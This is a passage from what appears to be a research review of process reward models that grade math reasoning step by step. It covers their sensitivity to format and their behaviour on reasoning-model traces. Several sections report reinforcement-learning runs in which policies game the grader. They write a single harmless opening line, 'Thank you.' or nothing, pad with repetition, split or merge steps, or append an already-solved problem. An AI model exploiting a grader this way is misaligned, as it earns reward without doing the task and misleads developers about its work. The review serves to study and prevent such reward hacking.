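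Reordering is harder to interpret. Shihab and colleagues tracked where each variable was defined and used, so that no step could come before something it depended on. Three annotators then read 500 edited traces without knowing which edit each had received. They judged 11.3% of the reordered traces invalid, compared with 3.6% of the padded ones and 1.1% of those with confidence words. Shihab and colleagues removed the rejected traces, but the annotators read only a sample. About one in nine of the unread reordered traces is probably invalid too, and a grader should lower its score for those.

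That is unlikely to explain the whole effect on Math-Shepherd, whose correlation fell from 0.381 to 0.229. Shihab and colleagues offer a second formula for this case. If reordering adds random noise to the scores, unrelated to whether the solution is correct, then

new correlation = old correlation × s/√(s² + n²)

where s is the standard deviation of the original scores and n that of the noise. To produce Math-Shepherd's fall, the noise would have to vary about 1.3 times as much as the original scores. Shihab and colleagues' own plot suggests something other than random noise, because the scores of corrupted solutions drift upwards while those of correct ones mostly stay where they were. Reordering seems to have hidden some of the errors from this grader.

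### Reconciling the results

Tiwari and colleagues found that the Qwen PRM hardly responds to wordiness, while Shihab and colleagues found that padding often raises its scores. Both results can be correct because the tests differed. Tiwari and colleagues added words to existing steps and used the lowest step score, whereas Shihab and colleagues added whole steps and used the mean. As the worked example shows, extra high-scoring steps raise the mean but don't change the minimum. Repeating the padding test with the minimum would show how much of the problem comes from the PRM and how much from the aggregation rule.

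The same goes for order. Moving a clause within a step changed Skywork's scores by 0.02 on average, while moving whole steps cut the scores' correlation with correctness by more than a quarter. This may be partly because Skywork and Math-Shepherd estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, which depends on how much of the work is already done. Doing the hard step first can raise the estimates for all later steps, so the mean estimate can change with the order even if the grader judges every step correctly.

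A grader's scores can therefore be almost unaffected by wording and still depend on format, because format includes the number and order of steps. Practical advice for developers depends on the grader and on the rule for combining step scores. For example, taking the minimum guards against padding, but averaging success estimates is a poor choice if a model can rearrange its steps.

Indifference to wording also doesn't show that a grader is fair to different methods. Every rewording of the averaging solution to the odd-number problem still multiplies the number of terms by their average. A grader might give a hundred such rewordings 0.9 each and give the solution that uses L-shaped strips 0.4.

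A grader's preference for common methods is harder to isolate than a preference for style, because changing the method also changes the steps, which may become longer or harder to check. Researchers would need valid solutions by common and rare methods, matched for length and difficulty, along with flawed versions of each. The flawed versions matter because a grader may simply be stricter with unfamiliar work. Suppose it passed 90% of valid and 30% of flawed solutions by the common method, and 60% of valid and 20% of flawed solutions by the rare one. A pass would triple the odds that a solution is correct, whichever method it used. But a valid solution by the rare method would be only two-thirds as likely to pass, and repeated training on the solutions that passed would steadily remove the rare method.

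## How graders respond to the traces of reasoning models

The tests so far used edited versions of short, orderly solutions. Reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to think at length before answering, usually write a long thinking trace and then a short, tidy final response. Developers trained most older PRMs on text like the final response, so thinking traces are unfamiliar to these graders even without editing. The traces therefore show how a grader responds when the format changes but the mathematics may still be good.

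### Tidy and untidy reasoning

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two differences in *ReasonFlux-PRM*. Thinking traces branch, as the model returns to earlier steps, tries other routes and revises its assumptions. They are also less coherent overall, with repeated subgoals and unproductive assumptions. In one example about two capacitors in series, the trace contains the right formula, followed by a remark that the formula for parallel circuits came up first and a question about whether another method would be cleaner.

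*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) prints several models' attempts at 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... + 99 − 100, which equals −50. NuminaMath-7B, a standard mathematical model, writes six numbered steps. It correctly finds 50 pairs that each sum to −1, then adds 100 a second time and answers 50. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, starts with "Okay, so I need to compute this series", tests its method on shorter sums, keeps looking for alternatives long after it has found the answer, and answers −50. A reasoning model based on Llama partly recalls a formula, tries it on two terms, gets −3/2 instead of −1, and drops it.

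It isn't obvious how to grade the line with the false formula, because the model writes the formula as a guess and immediately checks it. A labelling rule that treats every line as a claim would mark this line wrong, even though it did the solution no harm.

### Choosing steps with the Qwen PRM

Dontsov and colleagues tested whether a PRM could guide reasoning models. At each step, the model wrote five continuations, each ending at a blank line, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM picked the one to keep. The table compares the accuracy of a single unguided solution with that of a guided one.

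| Model | Type | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Standard | 11% → 18.8% | 36% → 48.0% | 11% → 19.5% |
| Mathstral-7B | Standard | 17% → 24.6% | 40% → 54.6% | 11% → 16.2% |
| NuminaMath-7B | Standard | 19% → 21.6% | 43% → 52.2% | 10% → 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Standard | 30% → 36.4% | 66% → 68.8% | 24% → 25.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 24% → 41.5% | 54% → 49.4% | 15% → 14.0% |
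| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 51% → 48.4% | 74% → 72.8% | 34% → 29.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Reasoning | 47% → 46.1% | 72% → 70.0% | 15% → 14.3% |

Dontsov and colleagues conclude that guidance improves standard models, with the largest relative gains at 70% or more, while reasoning models gain nothing or lose up to 14%. One figure in their table contradicts this. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on OlympiadBench rises by 73%, to well above its 32% chance of getting at least one right answer in four unguided attempts. The figure may be a misprint, but if it's real, it is among the largest gains in the study.

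The other eight results for reasoning models are all declines, but six are smaller than three percentage points. On 500 problems, chance can easily move accuracy by two points. The evidence that guidance didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

The unguided scores also look too low. Qwen3-8B gets 74% on MATH-500 in Dontsov and colleagues' tests, but *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) reports that it got 73.2% on the 2024 AIME, a much harder competition. A length limit or an error in extracting the answers may have lowered Dontsov and colleagues' scores, and either could affect guided and unguided solutions differently.

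Other work supports the basic finding, though. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the 72-billion-parameter version of the same PRM to choose among up to 64 complete solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. The PRM did no better than a majority vote. *VersaPRM* (2025) reports an exception with a PRM trained on several subjects. On law questions answered by DeepSeek-R1, weighting the votes by that PRM's scores was slightly better than a plain majority vote, and mathematical PRMs did worse.

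Unfamiliar format may explain these failures, but the graders may also be worse at finding errors than the models they grade. Feng and colleagues also asked the reasoning models to find errors in ProcessBench's ordinary short solutions. QwQ-32B averaged 83.7 and DeepSeek-R1 83.5, while the 72-billion-parameter PRM averaged 78.3. A grader that is worse at this task than the model it grades may add little, whatever format the model writes in.

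Dontsov and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the strongest standard model, gained just 4% to 5% in relative terms on two of the three benchmarks. But the DeepSeek model started out weaker than Qwen2.5-Math-7B on all three and still lost accuracy on two. DeepSeekMath, which also went through reinforcement learning but didn't learn to write thinking traces, gained a lot. Dontsov and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the thinking matters more than the reinforcement learning.

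### Looking inside the grader

Dontsov and colleagues inspected the PRM in two ways to find out why guidance failed, first using linear probes. This PRM processes text through 28 layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula used to predict something from those numbers, in this case the PRM's final score. If a probe works on an early layer, the information needed to predict the score is available before the PRM has done most of its processing.

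They collected 12,000 steps from each model and measured the probes by R², the share of variation in scores that a probe explains. On standard solutions, R² was near zero in the early layers and rose mainly in the second half of the network. On reasoning traces, it was already above 0.6 at the second layer. They infer that the PRM grades reasoning traces by shallow pattern matching.

The second inspection used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned set. Ideally each feature responds to something a person can recognise, such as equations or a type of punctuation. Dontsov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 features per layer and examined layer 15. For each feature they calculated

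preference = activity on reasoning traces / (activity on reasoning traces + activity on standard solutions)

Dontsov and colleagues kept features that scored above 0.7, meaning they were more than 2.3 times as active on reasoning traces, in at least 80% of 72 comparisons between sets of solutions. They then checked these features on 36 further comparisons. Of the 50 that remained, 10 responded to mathematical content or the way people discuss it. The other 40 responded to whitespace, special symbols, punctuation and similar details. They call this "direct mechanistic evidence" that the PRM relies on style.

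### Why the inspections don't settle it

The 40 features show that the PRM *represents* formatting. This is unsurprising, because its developers built it from a language model, which has to track whitespace and punctuation to predict text. The same search in the original language model might well find many of the same features.

The selection method also favours stylistic features. Reasoning traces and standard solutions cover the same mathematics in very different styles, so the features that best separate them should mostly be about style, even in a perfect grader. Features that check algebra would be active on both kinds of text, so the method would not select them. To interpret the 80% figure, we would need to know how many features are stylistic in a random sample, or among those more active on standard solutions, but Dontsov and colleagues report neither number.

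Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show how strong this effect can be. They picked features in ordinary language models by contrasting reasoning with other text, then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 59% to 94% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the remaining features they analysed, a language model wrote counterexamples, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine in the style of a thinking trace. None of the features met their criteria for tracking reasoning itself.

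One of the models they studied was an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the same kind of model as one of Dontsov and colleagues' three reasoning models. Contrasting two kinds of text therefore reveals mostly stylistic features even in a model that solves hard problems, so finding such features in a PRM can't show that the PRM ignores the mathematics.

Dontsov and colleagues didn't switch off any features, so their study doesn't show that these 40 affect the score. A better test would switch off the 40 features and compare the change in scores with the change from switching off 40 others that are equally active. Editing internal features is feasible, and researchers have tried it as a way to reduce format bias.

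The probes are more relevant because they at least predict the score. But R² depends on how much the scores vary:

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the probe / variance of the scores)

Suppose a probe is typically off by 0.1 on both reasoning traces and standard solutions. If the scores for the traces have a standard deviation of 0.2, R² is 0.75. If the scores for the solutions have a standard deviation of 0.11, R² is only 0.17, even though the probe is equally accurate on both. A fair comparison therefore also needs the spread of the scores, which Dontsov and colleagues don't report.

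Even a real difference could result from sensible grading. A thinking trace mixes lines of algebra with lines like "Let me try that", and a grader might reasonably score the two kinds differently. A probe on an early layer could easily distinguish them. Ruling out this explanation would require probes that predict scores among lines of the same kind, or that predict the grader's mistakes.

### Are older graders too strict with these traces?

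If a PRM distrusted traces in an unfamiliar style, we would expect it to mark valid steps as wrong. Yang and colleagues tested this on 800 solutions labeled by o1 and human annotators. The solutions came from a model trained to write long, self-correcting traces.

| Grader | Correct steps it passed | Share of its passes that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 97% | 63% |
| Math-Shepherd | 38% | 86% |
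| Skywork-PRM-7B | 35% | 94% |
| Yang and colleagues' PRM | 81% | 85% |

Math-Shepherd and Skywork failed most of the valid steps. The Qwen PRM, which Dontsov and colleagues inspected, passed almost all of them, but more than a third of the steps it passed were wrong, so its main problem with these traces was leniency. However, the model in this test had learned to divide its work into meaningful steps, whereas Dontsov and colleagues split traces at every blank line. The Qwen PRM might be stricter with the fragments this produces.

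Yang and colleagues also compared two kinds of solution that reached the right answer, those that were correct throughout and those that made a mistake and then corrected it. The Qwen PRM accepted 98% of the first group and 88% of the second, Skywork 93% and 59%, and Math-Shepherd 79% and 27%. The second group does contain false steps, so these gaps don't prove a bias against self-correction. A grader that applies the weakest-link rule should reject those solutions. Rejecting them is an error if the developer wants a trace that ends up with a sound argument, but not if the developer wants a flawless one.

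He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, collected 1,236 responses from early reasoning models, divided them into sections, and had people with postgraduate degrees grade each section. The Qwen PRM, the best of six tested, caught only 30% of the flawed sections, and only 35% of the sections it flagged were flawed. The PRMs did about equally well on short and long traces, so length alone doesn't seem to be the problem.

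Part of the low performance comes from how He and colleagues turned scores into verdicts. They flagged a section if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average for the whole dataset. Under this rule, Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM found only 2% of the flawed sections. But the section it scored lowest in each response was flawed about 32% of the time, so the threshold discarded information in the PRM's ranking.

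### Does backtracking deserve a lower grade?

A grader that marks down hesitation might be right to do so if hesitant traces are usually wrong. Annotators in He et al. judged about 68% of the reflections in the traces useless, meaning they didn't lead to the right answer. A reflection can be useless in this sense and still be a valid step, as when it checks earlier work and finds nothing wrong.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi studied when backtracking occurs in 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with thinking turned off, rated how strongly each line retracted or reconsidered earlier work. At moderate severity, at least 93% of correct traces backtracked at some point, as did almost all wrong ones, so the presence of backtracking is weak evidence of whether a trace is correct.

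The pattern of backtracking was more informative. On the 2024 problems, correct traces averaged about 1.9 clusters of nearby backtracks, and wrong ones about 4.7. In the last twentieth of a trace, the model backtracked on 4% to 5% of lines if the answer was right and 21% to 25% if it was wrong. Wrong traces also had more clusters in 11 other pairings of model and dataset.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also report that correct traces first backtrack earlier, after about 2,000 words, compared with 3,000 for wrong ones. But the median correct trace was 5,752 words long and the median wrong one 14,898, so the typical correct trace started backtracking later relative to its length.

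In their experiment with stopping traces early, early backtracks barely predicted whether a trace would be right. After 2,000 words, a rule based on backtracking discarded 22% of the traces for the 2024 problems. Of the remainder, 73.5% were right, compared with 73.2% of all traces, so the discarded traces were right about 72% of the time. The rule worked better after 12,000 words, when it discarded 27% of the traces and 79.4% of the rest were right. A simple length limit did slightly better, at 80.6%.

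Difficulty could explain much of the overall pattern, since hard problems cause both more backtracking and more wrong answers. To address this, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, sampled eight traces per question and compared traces for the same question, measuring how much more often a trace was right when it contained a given behaviour. The table shows the difference in percentage points for language models.

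| Behaviour | Reasoning model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects an earlier step | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Considers alternatives | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Expresses uncertainty | +0.6 | −9.4 |
| Confidence matches the strength of the reasoning | +30.5 | +51.8 |

For the reasoning model, expressing doubt was almost unrelated to whether the trace was right, while traces that corrected a step were more likely to be right. Across the language models tested, without controlling for the question, traces that expressed uncertainty were right 13.9 points less often. A grader trained on such data could learn to penalise doubt because doubt is more common on hard questions.

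GPT-4o assigned the labels after seeing the correct answer, so it could have called a trace's confidence justified because its answer was right. This is a serious worry because traces with well-matched confidence were right 99.6% of the time in the main data. The problem matters less for expressions of doubt, which a judge can recognise from the wording.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Nyandwi and colleagues check whether a trace contains any correction, while Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi count how often the model reconsiders. A successful correction can be a good sign even if frequent reconsideration is a bad one.

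A grader that estimates the chance of a right answer could reasonably lower its score after repeated late reversals, but a grader that judges validity has no reason to. "Wait, let me check" makes no mathematical claim, and a line that correctly retracts a mistake is valid. The mistake should still get a low grade, as it does when Xie and colleagues relabel steps that are corrected later.

### Graders built for long traces

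Yang and colleagues trained their PRM to recognise both mistakes and recoveries, and it is much better balanced than the older PRMs in the step-level table. But when it guided a model's solutions by choosing among eight candidates at each step, it reached 75.0% on MATH-500, only slightly above Skywork (74.0%) and the Qwen PRM (73.8%).

Zou and colleagues first tested the older PRMs as a way to choose training data. They used each PRM to select 1,000 of 59,000 thinking traces, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on the selection. On MATH-500, the model scored 67.8% when trained on traces selected by Math-Shepherd, 73.2% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM and 77.0% with the 72-billion-parameter one. It scored 68.4% when trained on random traces and 78.8% when trained on traces selected by people.

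They blame the mismatch in format, partly because the largest PRM did better when it read only the final responses. But the improvement on MATH-500 was four problems, from 77.0% to 77.8%. They also note that this PRM separated DeepSeek-R1's work from Gemini's more clearly when it scored the final responses. A grader could tell two models apart by their style, so clearer separation isn't evidence of better grading.

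Their own grader, ReasonFlux-PRM, learns from three scores for each thinking step:

- its similarity in meaning to the corresponding step of the final response
- GPT-4o's judgment of its quality
- its similarity to the previous step, compared with steps from unrelated traces

The training target is an average that weights each score r in proportion to exp(r), so the highest score counts most. A separate score for the whole trace measures how often another model solves the problem when it follows the trace's overall strategy.

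Two of the three step scores measure resemblance, which can favour format over substance. Suppose a model considers the L-shaped strips for the odd-number sum, then switches to the averaging method and presents that in its final response. In an invented example, a valid step about the strips might get 0.3 for similarity to the response, 0.9 for quality and 0.3 for continuity, for a target of 0.59. A false count of the terms might get 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 on the same scores, for a target of 0.60. A false step in the method the model presents could therefore outscore a valid step in one it abandoned.

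ReasonFlux-PRM nevertheless did better than the older PRMs in all of Zou and colleagues' main comparisons. A model fine-tuned on traces selected by ReasonFlux-PRM scored 84.8% on MATH-500, six points more than one fine-tuned on traces selected by people. Adding ReasonFlux-PRM's scores to the reward in reinforcement learning raised a reasoning model's accuracy by an average of 5.0 points across four benchmarks, compared with rewarding right answers alone.

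The older Qwen PRM also raised that reasoning model's accuracy by an average of 2.2 points, compared with only 0.8 for a standard model. Dontsov and colleagues found the opposite when the same PRM chose steps, so the incompatibility between older PRMs and reasoning models seems to depend on how developers use the scores.

Zou and colleagues judge ReasonFlux-PRM by how much it improves the final answers of other models, and the gains are good evidence that it is useful. They don't test it against human step labels for long traces, such as the labels He and colleagues collected. It could have become better at recognising valid but untidy reasoning, or at recognising thinking that resembles a polished solution, and either could improve final answers.

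## What models learn when a step grader sets the reward

A fixed test measures a grader on text from models that weren't trained against it. In reinforcement learning, the policy drifts towards whatever scores well, so a rare feature that the grader rewards can become common. Suppose one trace in 100 contains a phrase that raises its score by 0.3. In a fixed test, the phrase adds 0.003 to the average score. Under the exponential formula in the theory section, with T = 0.05, training would put the phrase in about 80% of traces, and it would then add 0.24 to the average.

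### Reward without accuracy

After their static tests, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, on problems from the 2024 AIME in two separate runs. Both runs used GRPO with a PRM's score as the only reward. One run used Skywork-1.5B's score for the last step, and the other used the Qwen PRM's lowest step score.

With Skywork-1.5B as the grader, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy on the same problems peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

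That sentence contains no mistake, so a grader that looks for the first wrong step is right to pass it. But nothing in the reward penalizes the missing solution. Under the minimum rule, one harmless line that scores 1.0 earns a higher reward than any real attempt with even one doubtful step. This run is therefore better evidence of a badly designed reward than of a grader swayed by format.

The low accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model this small solves almost no AIME problems. A reward for right answers would have given it very little to learn from too, and Tiwari and colleagues don't report such a run. The rise in reward is harder to explain this way, because Skywork's score is supposed to estimate the chance of a right answer, and a well-calibrated score would have stayed near 0.03.

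### How much of the reward was wording

To find out what Skywork-1.5B was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained model attempt 2025 AIME problems, then reworded its traces without changing the mathematics.

| Traces | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the mean reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. In static tests, rewording ordinary traces lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on average. The two results are compatible if the model learned phrasing that the grader scores highly and that ordinary traces rarely contain.

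However, the static tests used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork grader, while the training run used the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The smaller grader was much easier to fool when Tiwari and colleagues searched for token strings that raise scores, and it may be more sensitive to wording in general. Scoring reworded traces from the *untrained* model would have settled this. For example, if rewording had lowered their scores by 0.05, the gain from training would have been 0.276 with both sets of traces reworded, and the share due to learned wording would have been 30% instead of 43%.

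Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57% the "content component", but we know only that it remained after rewording. Some of it could still come from the number and order of steps, which rewording mostly leaves alone. They also describe the trained model's traces as elaborate but flawed, so much of the remaining reward probably doesn't reflect valid reasoning. The 57% could also understate the role of substance, because rewording can turn a vague claim into a plainly false one, and a grader that then lowers its score is responding to substance.

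The 43% is best read as a rough estimate for one small model, one small grader and very hard problems. But it shows that even if wording doesn't affect a grader's scores on ordinary traces, it may affect them after training.

### Adding up the scores or taking the worst

Cheng and colleagues compared two ways of turning step scores into rewards. The nine-step response described in the first section, in which three planning steps precede a faulty solution, shows why the choice matters. Its step scores are below, with the credit each step gets when the rewards are summed.

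| Step | Part | Score | Credit: sum of this score and all later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 4 | Solution | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| 5 | Solution | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| 6 | Solution | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| 7 | Solution | −0.70 | −1.24 |
| 8 | Solution | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| 9 | Solution | −0.32 | −0.32 |

The whole response earns 2.54. It would have earned 2.71 if the model had stopped after step 3, so leaving out the solution increases the reward. In one published example of the behavior this reward produces, a model asked to evaluate a sum of three trigonometric terms writes seven steps with headings about which identities to use. The last step is to add the results, but the model never calculates anything.

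The minimum rule scores the whole response at −0.70 but would score the three planning steps alone at 0.75, so it also rewards stopping before anything can go wrong.

Cheng and colleagues implement the minimum by multiplying each score r_i by a weight and then summing as usual:

weight_i = exp(−r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/τ)

A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score, and the experiments used 0.1. A PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K provided the rewards for training three Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems. When the scores were summed for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to around 30%. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

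At training step 270, the model began to exploit the grader even under the minimum rule, and the same thing eventually happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The model typically wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM scores each reasoning step using only the text before it, so its score can't reflect that no solution follows.

Adding a reward for right answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable. The table gives average accuracy across the five benchmarks.

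| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Right answers only | Step scores, plus answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Rewarding step scores alone worked about as well as rewarding correct answers alone, and runs that used step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. But these results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out the damage that came later. A developer would need some known answers to tell when to stop training.

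The benefit of combining the two rewards is less certain than it appears from the table. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the four-point advantage over step scores alone comes almost entirely from one set of 40 questions, where the model got 33 right instead of 24. On the other four benchmarks, the advantage averages 0.6 points. The other two models also improved, by two and three points. However, the five benchmark scores behind the 45.6% for Qwen2.5-7B also appear in an appendix as the results of a run that did use answers, so one of the labels may be wrong.

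A model can also exploit the step grader while still giving right answers. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a combined run, training collapsed at training step 365, within five steps of the first long, repetitive responses that ended in a right answer. They tried giving such responses no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that their repetition check missed.

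Layout caused another failure. In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of other responses, to see which responses did better than expected. Cheng and colleagues tried one baseline that penalised responses with more steps. Their software split steps at blank lines, so the model stopped leaving blank lines and wrote each solution as a single step. In the published example, the model has to find a median of a triangle with sides of 34, 34 and 32. Within that one step, it places the corners so that the third side isn't 32 and gets √545 instead of 30.

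### Shorter solutions and null results

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* reports two attempts to use step scores in the reward for URSA, a system for mathematics problems with images. One added the average step score to the reward for a right answer, and the other gave each step its own score as well. Although every problem had a known right answer, both attempts produced lower accuracy on 500 test problems than rewarding right answers alone. The model's solutions also became shorter, with fewer steps.

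The developers blame the PRM's training labels. Once a solution contains an error, later steps rarely lead to the right answer, so the PRM learned to give lower scores towards the end of a solution. If it scores five sound steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the average is 0.78, but a solution that stops after two steps averages 0.9. The answer reward may have kept the model from writing nothing, but the model still had an incentive to write less. The developers describe the resulting behaviour as passive, with the model relying on simple heuristics and familiar patterns.

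In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) tested several step rewards and found none effective on either of two datasets. They trained three small Qwen models to draw a conclusion only if the premises support it. In one dataset, the model must work out the price of a dish from a chain of comparisons with other dishes, and in the other it must decide whether a statement follows from a set of rules. The researchers split traces by sentence, by line and by explicit tags, and scored the steps with a language-model judge, with a rule that matched intermediate values, and with a measure of the model's uncertainty.

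They give no figures for these attempts, so it's hard to say how close any of them came. Format bias can't be the whole explanation, because a rule that matches intermediate values ignores tone and polish. The tasks were also so hard for these models that rewarding right answers often failed too. On the price questions, rewarding right answers taught all three models to answer "Unknown" every time.

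### Runs in which step grading helped

Several developers have used step graders to raise accuracy above what rewarding correct final answers alone achieved. In one approach, the grader checks every step, but the policy's reward depends only on the grader's overall verdict. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter grader to explain its judgment of each step and then give a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to write clearly marked steps, then trained it using that verdict as the reward.

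| Reward | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 34.5% |
| Right answers | 43.9% |
| Verdict of a step grader that gives no reasons | 44.1% |
| Verdict of a step grader that gives reasons | 47.4% |

Random rewards left accuracy where it started, so the gain didn't come from extra training alone. Checking the steps also seems to have helped. On a smaller set of three benchmarks, the model trained with the grader that explained each step reached 41.1% accuracy, compared with 33.5% for the model trained with a grader that had learned to give only a final verdict.

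Rahman and colleagues then tried paying for the steps directly:

reward = 0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (verdict, 0 or 1)

This did worst of the four designs they compared, because the model split simple operations into many tiny steps. Like padding, splitting steps raises the average without fixing any mistake. For example, splitting each sound line of the flawed four-line trace into three would raise the first part of the reward from 0.30 to 0.36. Another design divided each step's reward by the number of steps, which led the model to put its whole solution into one step.

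The model could exploit even the overall verdict. Without strict layout rules, it learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The grader judged the appended problem and gave a perfect score, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. In this case, checking the format made the reward depend more on substance, because the grader then had to judge the assigned problem.

Another approach is to count step scores only when the final answer is right. URSA's developers adopted this after their first attempts failed. They noticed that the PRM's raw scores made a poor reward, but that it could still rank solutions and locate errors during training. Their revised reward is 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, reduced to 0.5 if the PRM's score falls by 30% or more between two consecutive steps. This raised average performance on six benchmarks by 6.8% in relative terms, compared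 with 3.1% when they rewarded right answers alone. Reducing the reward to 0 instead of 0.5 after such a drop worked less well.

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, applied a similar rule to questions about a given passage. If the answer is wrong, every sentence of the reasoning gets −1. If it is right, a grader checks whether the passage supports each sentence. At first the models exploited this by writing true sentences that added nothing, so Nie and colleagues penalised repeated phrases, as well as sentences that closely resembled earlier ones. They also cut traces off at the first unsupported sentence and had the model continue from there, so that training could compare the bad continuation with a new one.

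For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the accuracy score rose from 44.9 to 62.3, whereas rewarding only right answers lowered it to 38.7. The step scores explain only part of the gain, since the accuracy score reached just 54.3 without the new continuations and 54.7 without the penalty for recurring phrases. Nie and colleagues also checked the reasoning with a different model from the one that set the reward. On news articles, the share of unsupported sentences in traces with right answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. This is better evidence of improved reasoning than a gain in final answers, although both models could miss the same errors.

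### What separated success from failure

In the approaches just described, a model can't earn much reward by writing a pleasant opening line and stopping, because it needs either a right answer or a finished solution that a grader judges to work. That is probably the most important difference from the runs of Tiwari and colleagues, where the step scores were the whole reward.

Problem difficulty also matters. The three Qwen models that Cheng and colleagues used already solved 61% to 72% of MATH-500 problems before training, so their attempts would have included good solutions for a PRM to reinforce. The model that Tiwari and colleagues trained on AIME problems almost never produced a good solution.

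Neither difference explains the results of Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They reran Cheng and colleagues' minimum-based training with two PRMs built from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One learned from the human labels in PRM800K. The other learned from the same solutions without the labels, using the probabilities the underlying model assigned to each step being right or wrong.

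With the human-labelled PRM as the only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began exploiting the grader in fewer than 50 training steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did so after several hundred. With the unlabelled PRM, both models finished training with no sign of exploitation, and the 1.5B model averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when trained on right answers. A third model, Qwen2.5-7B, exploited both PRMs before training ended.

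These runs also cast doubt on the idea that a few known answers are enough to stop models exploiting a grader. Gadetsky and colleagues added known answers for 10% of the problems, as Cheng and colleagues had, but models still learned to exploit the human-labelled PRM. The two results may conflict because the graders differed, since Cheng and colleagues built theirs from a smaller model that specialises in mathematics. Gadetsky and colleagues haven't established why their unlabelled PRM held up better.

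The unlabelled PRM was not unusually good at finding errors, so that can't explain its result. It averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, while the PRM that Cheng and colleagues trained on human labels scored 57.5 and was still exploited. Rahman and colleagues saw a smaller reversal. Their grader that gave no reasons scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, ahead of 65.7 for the one that explained its grades, but it produced the weaker model. Developers therefore can't tell from a benchmark of existing solutions which grader will hold up during training.

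Apart from Nie and colleagues' check on unsupported sentences, the evidence that these runs succeeded is mostly final-answer accuracy. None of the runs measured whether valid but unconventional derivations became rarer. Requiring a correct answer wouldn't protect such derivations, for the reason given in the theory section. Under URSA's rule, for example, a sound solution by an unfamiliar method receives half the reward of a conventional one if a single step makes the PRM's score drop.

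## Training experiments in which format stands in for correctness

In the previous section, the main evidence that training had worked was more accurate final answers. But answers can also improve when training ignores whether the reasoning is right. Researchers have shown this with reinforcement learning that rewards only a response's format, and with fine-tuning on traces that contain wrong numbers, steps out of order or steps from a different problem.

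### Rewarding a box and a length

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained six models on competition problems with rewards that did not depend on whether the answer was correct. Under the simplest reward, a response earned 1 point if it put its final answer in a box and the contents were well-formed mathematics. An empty box or "x +* 2" earned nothing. On the odd-number problem, a boxed 90 would earn as much as a boxed 100.

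Another version added a reward for length. If x is the length of the response as a fraction of the maximum, then

length reward = 1 − (1 − x/0.5)² if x is 0.5 or less

length reward = 1 − 2 × ((x − 0.5)/0.5)² if x is more than 0.5

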